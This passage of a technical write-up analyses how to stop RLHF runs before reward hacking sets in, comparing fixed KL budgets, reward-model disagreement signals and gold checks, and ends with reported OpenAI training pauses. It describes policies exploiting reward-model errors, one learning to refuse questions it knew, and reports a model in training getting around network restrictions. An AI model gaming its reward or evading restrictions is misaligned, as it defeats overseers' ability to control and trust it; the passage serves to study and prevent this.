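Optimization also affects how much reward models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the same summaries at intervals during reinforcement learning. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models had different pretraining. Rising disagreement is therefore a useful warning, though stable disagreement doesn't rule out errors that all the models share.

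Signals that measure distance from familiar responses, such as the outlier tests of Miao and colleagues, don't depend on disagreement among the reward models. They may detect that a policy has suddenly started writing mostly lists, even when every reward model scores those lists highly. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend this approach for future work.

A small amount of reliable information can also limit shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the evaluator was given the correct answers to some of the training problems. With answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1% it declined slightly instead of collapsing. This worked on math problems with definite answers, and it may work less well where people disagree about which response is better.

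### When the gold reward shares the errors

A fixed budget depends on the gold measurements from the trial run, not on disagreement. If the gold reward model makes the same mistakes as the proxies, those measurements place the gold peak too late.

The experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues show signs of such shared errors. Their larger T5 reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so they also evaluated the policies with PaLM-2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM-2's evaluations showed more reward hacking than the T5 scores did, with win rates that fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. A developer who set a budget from the T5 scores would have allowed too much optimization. PaLM-2 may have shared some errors with the proxies too, so the true decline could have started even earlier.

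Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by defining quality as their gold reward model's score, but a developer who uses a larger reward model in place of human judgment can't avoid it.

An error that the gold model shares with the proxy can make a budget much too large. In the earlier example with a = 3 and b = 1, the measured gain peaks at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. Suppose that 0.5 points of the measured gain per unit of d come from a shared error. The true curve then has a = 2.5 and peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, so a budget of 55 nats loses 18% of the maximum true gain. If the shared error is 1 point per unit of d, the true gain peaks at 7 nats and has fallen to zero by 55 nats.

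Setting the budget at half the measured peak, as a precaution against estimation error, also helps against shared errors. A budget of 27 nats loses only about 1% of the true gain with the smaller shared error, but still loses about 33% with the larger one.

More measurements with the same gold model can't correct this, because they only locate the wrong peak more precisely. The developer can instead have people compare the checkpoint at the measured peak with one at a quarter of its KL divergence. In the example with the smaller shared error, the gain measured by the gold model grows by 18% from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, while the true gain falls by 16%. If people prefer the earlier checkpoint, the budget is too large.

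A developer who looks only at the average gold reward can miss a problem, even if the gold measure is exact. Yue and Vance also tested two of the judges with a more lenient threshold, at which they accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The trained 8-billion-parameter model's true average reward was then 81 to 82 points out of 100, almost the same as the 82 it earned with each judge's default threshold. But it refused to answer 42% of the questions about former capitals that it knew with one judge, and 38% with the other. A trial run would have to measure gold reward separately for different kinds of questions to find such a loss.

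Disagreement thresholds have the same weakness when developers choose them from trial runs. If a gold model places the peak too late, the threshold will be set at the level of disagreement the reward models reached after the policy had already begun to get worse. The human comparison of two checkpoints is therefore worth making before developers rely on either a budget or a threshold.

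## Choosing a rule and combining the two

The table compares gold checks with a fixed budget and two uses of disagreement. With gold checks, the developer measures gold reward at intervals and stops when it falls.

| | Fixed budget | Stop on disagreement | Penalize disagreement | Stop on gold checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Trial runs with gold measurements | Several reward models, and trial runs to set the threshold | Several reward models, and trial runs to set the penalty's strength | A gold measure, and a rule for how large a drop counts |
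| Cost during the run | Almost none | Every reward model scores one batch per check | Every reward model scores every response | Human labels or exact tests at each check |
| Gradual overoptimization | Small loss even if the budget is somewhat wrong | May stop well before or after the gold peak | Reduces it, and may need a KL penalty as well | Stops if the checks can detect a small decline |
| Sudden exploit | Helps only if the budget ends first | Stops if the reward models disagree about the exploit | Weakens exploits that only some reward models favor | Stops at the next check |
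| Shared error | Still ends the run, but too late if the gold measure has the same error | No alarm | No effect | Stops, unless the gold measure has the same error |
| Recipe differs from the trials | No longer certified | Still responds, but the threshold may be wrong | Still acts, but its strength may be wrong | Still works |

Of the hybrid methods, Moskovitz and colleagues' proxy points belong with the fixed budgets, while Karwowski and colleagues' angle rule falls between a fixed budget and a runtime signal.

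Gold checks do best in the table, but detecting a small decline can take thousands of human comparisons per check, so most developers can afford only a few. The main argument for using both of the cheaper rules is that they tend to fail in different cases. A budget limits how long a run can exploit an error that all the reward models share, and disagreement among the models can stop a run whose exploit appeared in none of the trials.

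### Comparisons on the same runs

No published experiment appears to have compared a certified budget with stopping on ensemble disagreement on the same runs. The closest comparison on real runs is in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), though it doesn't involve a reward model. A 4-billion-parameter language model learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes text and a second model, the teacher, gives the probability each token should have had. The adaptive rule stopped a run once a measured KL divergence had fallen far enough. The table gives the average accuracy over nine runs for fixed stops.

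| Stop at step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40 | 33.13% |
| 60 | 31.41% |
| 100 | 27.92% |
| 200 | 30.39% |
| 260 | 29.75% |

Choosing the best recorded checkpoint of each run would have given 33.23%, so no adaptive rule could have beaten step 40 by more than 0.10 points. The possible gain was this small because the runs peaked at very similar times. The two KL thresholds that stopped earliest selected step 40 in every run, and the others stopped later and did worse.

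That only weakly favors fixed budgets, because the comparison identifies step 40 using the accuracy of the same nine runs, and stopping only 20 steps later loses 1.7 points. As the paper notes, the result doesn't validate a step or a threshold for a new pair of models.

The *EvalStop* simulation by Zhang and colleagues favored adaptive stopping because the fixed cutoff halted most of the healthy runs. But the fixed cutoff, which stopped every RLHF run halfway, saved 46.5% of the planned computation, while stopping after two successive drops in the evaluation score saved 9.9%. Which rule looks better therefore depends on how much it matters to lose a healthy run.

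Miao and colleagues also tested early stopping with their outlier detector on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, the stopped policy did better than policies trained against the same ordinary reward model without early stopping, with or without a KL penalty. The test didn't include a budget set from trial runs, which might have stopped training at about the same point.

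Some adaptive rules detect a different problem. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for good training settings that abandons a trial when

(increase in KL in one step) / KL > threshold

for several steps in a row. It also abandons trials whose training reward drops sharply or stays at zero. The thresholds are strict, so that the search doesn't discard promising settings.

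This rule can catch unstable training, but it is poorly suited to detecting overoptimization. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the ratio at step s is about 2/s. It falls from roughly 20% at step 10 to 2% at step 100, so the alarm is less likely to trigger later in training, when overoptimization is more likely. The reward condition doesn't help either, because proxy reward keeps rising in an overoptimized run.

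### A procedure that uses both

In a combined procedure, trial runs set a ceiling on optimization, a runtime signal can stop the run earlier, and gold checks are scheduled during the run. Before the run starts, the developer writes down these rules and what will happen after a stop.

The ceiling comes from trials of the same recipe and has a stated failure rate. The developer can express it in both steps and nats and end the run at whichever limit comes first. If the recipe has changed in a way that voids the certificate, the developer should treat the run as another trial.

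In the combined rule, the signal can end a run before the ceiling but can't extend it past the ceiling. This makes it safe to add a signal of unknown quality, because it can't increase the share of runs that pass onset, and at worst it causes false stops.

That argument counts every run the developer starts, so it doesn't hold for finished runs if the developer replaces each stopped run with a new one. Suppose 20 of 200 runs pass onset, and the signal misses all of them but stops 18 of the 180 healthy runs. Then 20 of the 182 finished runs are past onset, or 11% instead of 10%. Replacing stopped runs can therefore make the results slightly worse if the signal mainly reacts to harmless changes.

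Developers should run gold checks whether or not the signal has changed, for example at half the ceiling and at the ceiling. If they measured gold reward only after an alarm, they would never examine the runs in which a shared error keeps the signal from changing. If 1% of the policy's responses are exploits, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The labelers still have to recognize it as an exploit.

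After an alarm, the developer pauses training and measures gold reward at the current checkpoint and at one or two saved before the signal rose.

| Gold measurements | Next step |
|---|---|
| Quality has fallen, or labelers find an exploit | End the run, return to the best earlier checkpoint, fix the reward and run new trials |
| Quality is unchanged or better | Resume toward the same ceiling and record a false stop |
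| The difference is too small to judge | Collect one more batch of labels, of a size fixed in advance; if the result is still unclear, keep the last checkpoint before the alarm |

If the developer resumes the run, the signal will probably still be above its threshold and would stop the run again at the next check. Raising the threshold would make it depend on the same run it is used to monitor. It is simpler to ignore the signal for the rest of that run and schedule more gold checks instead.

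Writing the rule in advance matters because a developer who has already paid for most of the training will be tempted to explain an alarm away. The rule should also cover missing data. If a reward model crashes and the signal can't be computed, training should pause as it would after an alarm.

### An example with 200 runs

Suppose a developer plans 200 runs, and 20 of them would pass onset before the ceiling. The signal stops 60% of these 20 in time and falsely stops 10% of the other 180. That makes 12 correct stops and 18 false ones, so only 40% of the stops are correct, and the signal misses 8 of the 20 runs that would pass onset.

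Now suppose that half of the 20 onsets come from errors that all the reward models share, which disagreement can't reveal. The signal catches 80% of the other 10.

| | Signal catches 60% of all onsets | Half of the onsets come from shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stops | 12 | 8 |
| False stops | 18 | 18 |
| Missed runs | 8 | 12 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 40% | 31% |
| Share of unstopped runs past onset | 4.7% | 6.9% |

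A developer who tested the signal only on exploits that some reward models reject would measure a catch rate of 80% and expect the signal to miss 4 runs, but it actually misses 12.

Most alarms are false in both cases, mainly because few runs go wrong. If 120 of the 200 runs passed onset, the same share as in the simulated RLHF runs of *EvalStop*, a signal that caught 60% of them and stopped 10% of the rest would make 72 correct stops and 8 false ones. That makes 90% of its alarms correct, although the signal is no better. A developer shouldn't discard a signal just because most of its alarms are false, or trust one because most were correct in trials where hacking was common.

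Trial runs also measure the catch rate imprecisely. If the 60% came from 12 catches in 20 trials that passed onset, its 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to 81%.

### What each mistake costs

Let F be the cost of a false stop and M the cost of letting a run continue past onset. With the ceiling alone, the 200 runs cost 20M. Adding the signal changes this to 8M + 18F, ignoring the cost of correct stops and of computing the signal. The signal is worth adding if

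12M > 18F, so M > 1.5F

When half of the onsets come from shared errors, the signal prevents only 8 failures, and M has to exceed 2.25F.

In general, if a share p of runs would pass onset before the ceiling, and the signal catches a share c of those and falsely stops a share f of the rest, it is worth adding when

M/F > (1 − p) f / (p c)

The table gives this break-even ratio for a false-stop rate of 10%.

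| Runs past onset before the ceiling | Signal catches 60% | Signal catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 16.5 | 24.8 |

The first row is for a ceiling at the 20th percentile of onsets, as in *SimHack*. With a much safer ceiling, the same signal mostly interrupts healthy runs, so it is worth using only if a missed stop would be very harmful.

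The cost ratio also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the false-stop rate from 10% to 2% but lowers the catch rate from 60% to 40%. The 200 runs then cost 12M + 3.6F instead of 8M + 18F. The original threshold is better only if a miss costs more than 3.6 times as much as a false stop (M > 3.6F).

A developer could lower the ceiling instead of adding a signal. Suppose a lower ceiling would also leave only 8 runs past onset, but each of the 200 runs would lose 5% of its improvement. The total loss would equal the full improvement from 10 runs. The signal's 18 false stops would lose as much if each gave up about 56% of a run's improvement, so a signal that mostly stops runs late, or lets healthy ones resume, may lose less. But the lower ceiling also protects against shared errors, which makes it more attractive when the developer can't tell how common those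 errors are.

The developer can reduce both F and M. Resuming after a false stop limits F to the gold measurements and the delay. Checking every finished run before deployment reduces M, because a bad policy then only wastes computation. If onset is defined as half of responses being hacks, and labelers can recognize hacks, a random sample of ten responses will contain none only about once in 1,000 cases. Checking the 170 unstopped runs in the first example this way would take 1,700 labels. If onset is defined as 5% hacks, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 59 responses per run, or about 10,000 labels in total.

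If the final check is reliable, the uncertainty signal mainly saves computation, so a developer whose runs take little computation may not need it. But the final check comes too late if a policy can do damage during training, for instance through access to tools and computer networks.

### Letting a quiet signal extend the ceiling

A certified ceiling stops most runs before onset. In the example, 180 of the 200 runs have not reached onset at the ceiling, and some of them would keep improving. If the uncertainty signal has not fired, the probability that a run has passed onset falls from 10% to 4.7%, so it seems wasteful to stop that run at the same point as an unmonitored one.

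But this evidence covers the training run only up to the ceiling. The signal can't be used to estimate how many runs go wrong in the next few hundred steps, because an exploit that the policy hasn't yet discovered causes no disagreement.

Suppose the developer extends every quiet run, and 40 of the 162 healthy ones pass onset during the extension. If the signal catches 60% of these, it misses 16. With the 8 it missed earlier, 24 runs end up past onset, more than the 20 that would have passed it with the original ceiling and no signal. If half of the onsets come from shared errors, the signal catches only 40%, so it misses 24 of the 40 and 12 of the earlier 20, for a total of 36.

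The other 122 healthy runs may benefit from the extension. With gradual overoptimization, the gain is probably small if the ceiling was close to the peak, because the gold curve is nearly flat there. The argument for extending is stronger if the developer set the ceiling far below the peak to avoid a rare exploit.

In that case, the developer can certify the extension. In a new set of trials, each run continues beyond the old ceiling if the signal is quiet and stops at a higher one. If 59 such runs finish without passing onset, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the whole rule fails in at most 5% of runs. Since the trials used the signal, the higher ceiling is valid only with the same signal and threshold. Without those trials, a quiet signal isn't enough reason to extend the ceiling.

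A good result from a gold check at the ceiling is better evidence than a low uncertainty signal, because the check can reveal shared errors. But it describes only the current checkpoint, so it would justify a short extension followed by another check. After several extensions, the developer is no longer following a certified budget but stopping on gold checks, and bears their full cost.

### Approval and pauses at OpenAI

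In 2026, OpenAI combined approval in advance with stopping in response to events, although for broader risks than a falling gold reward. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about risk. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

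Under the guidelines, OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing all related runs, even after approval, if a new finding such as a security flaw could invalidate the safety case, according to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Before approval, a member of another team writes a report looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

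OpenAI had already stopped training because of specific events. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. At the time of the August announcement, the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones.

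According to the same post, when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This default accepts more false stops to avoid missed ones, which makes sense when a missed stop could harm people outside the company. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. If a disagreement signal added 20% to the cost of a whole run, monitoring the 200 runs in the example would cost the same as 40 additional runs, which is more than the cost of losing all 18 falsely stopped runs.

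Another pause began after a model in training got around network restrictions on September 20. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was pausing internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that models need a safety review before they move to the next stage.

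These pauses followed security incidents and evidence about a model's capabilities, not disagreement among reward models, so they don't show whether an ensemble signal would stop training at the right time. Unlike a certified budget, a safety case addresses whether a run may continue and doesn't have to specify the step at which gold reward will peak.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes a version of this approach in which outside auditors must accept a company's safety case before it can deploy a model. Westover compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, even though the brakes may work worse than expected. The same risk is a reason to set a training ceiling well below the earliest failure in the trials. Westover also expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgments made under pressure to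 continue. A ceiling backed by 59 trials without a failure depends less on judgment, but only for failures that the gold measure can detect.
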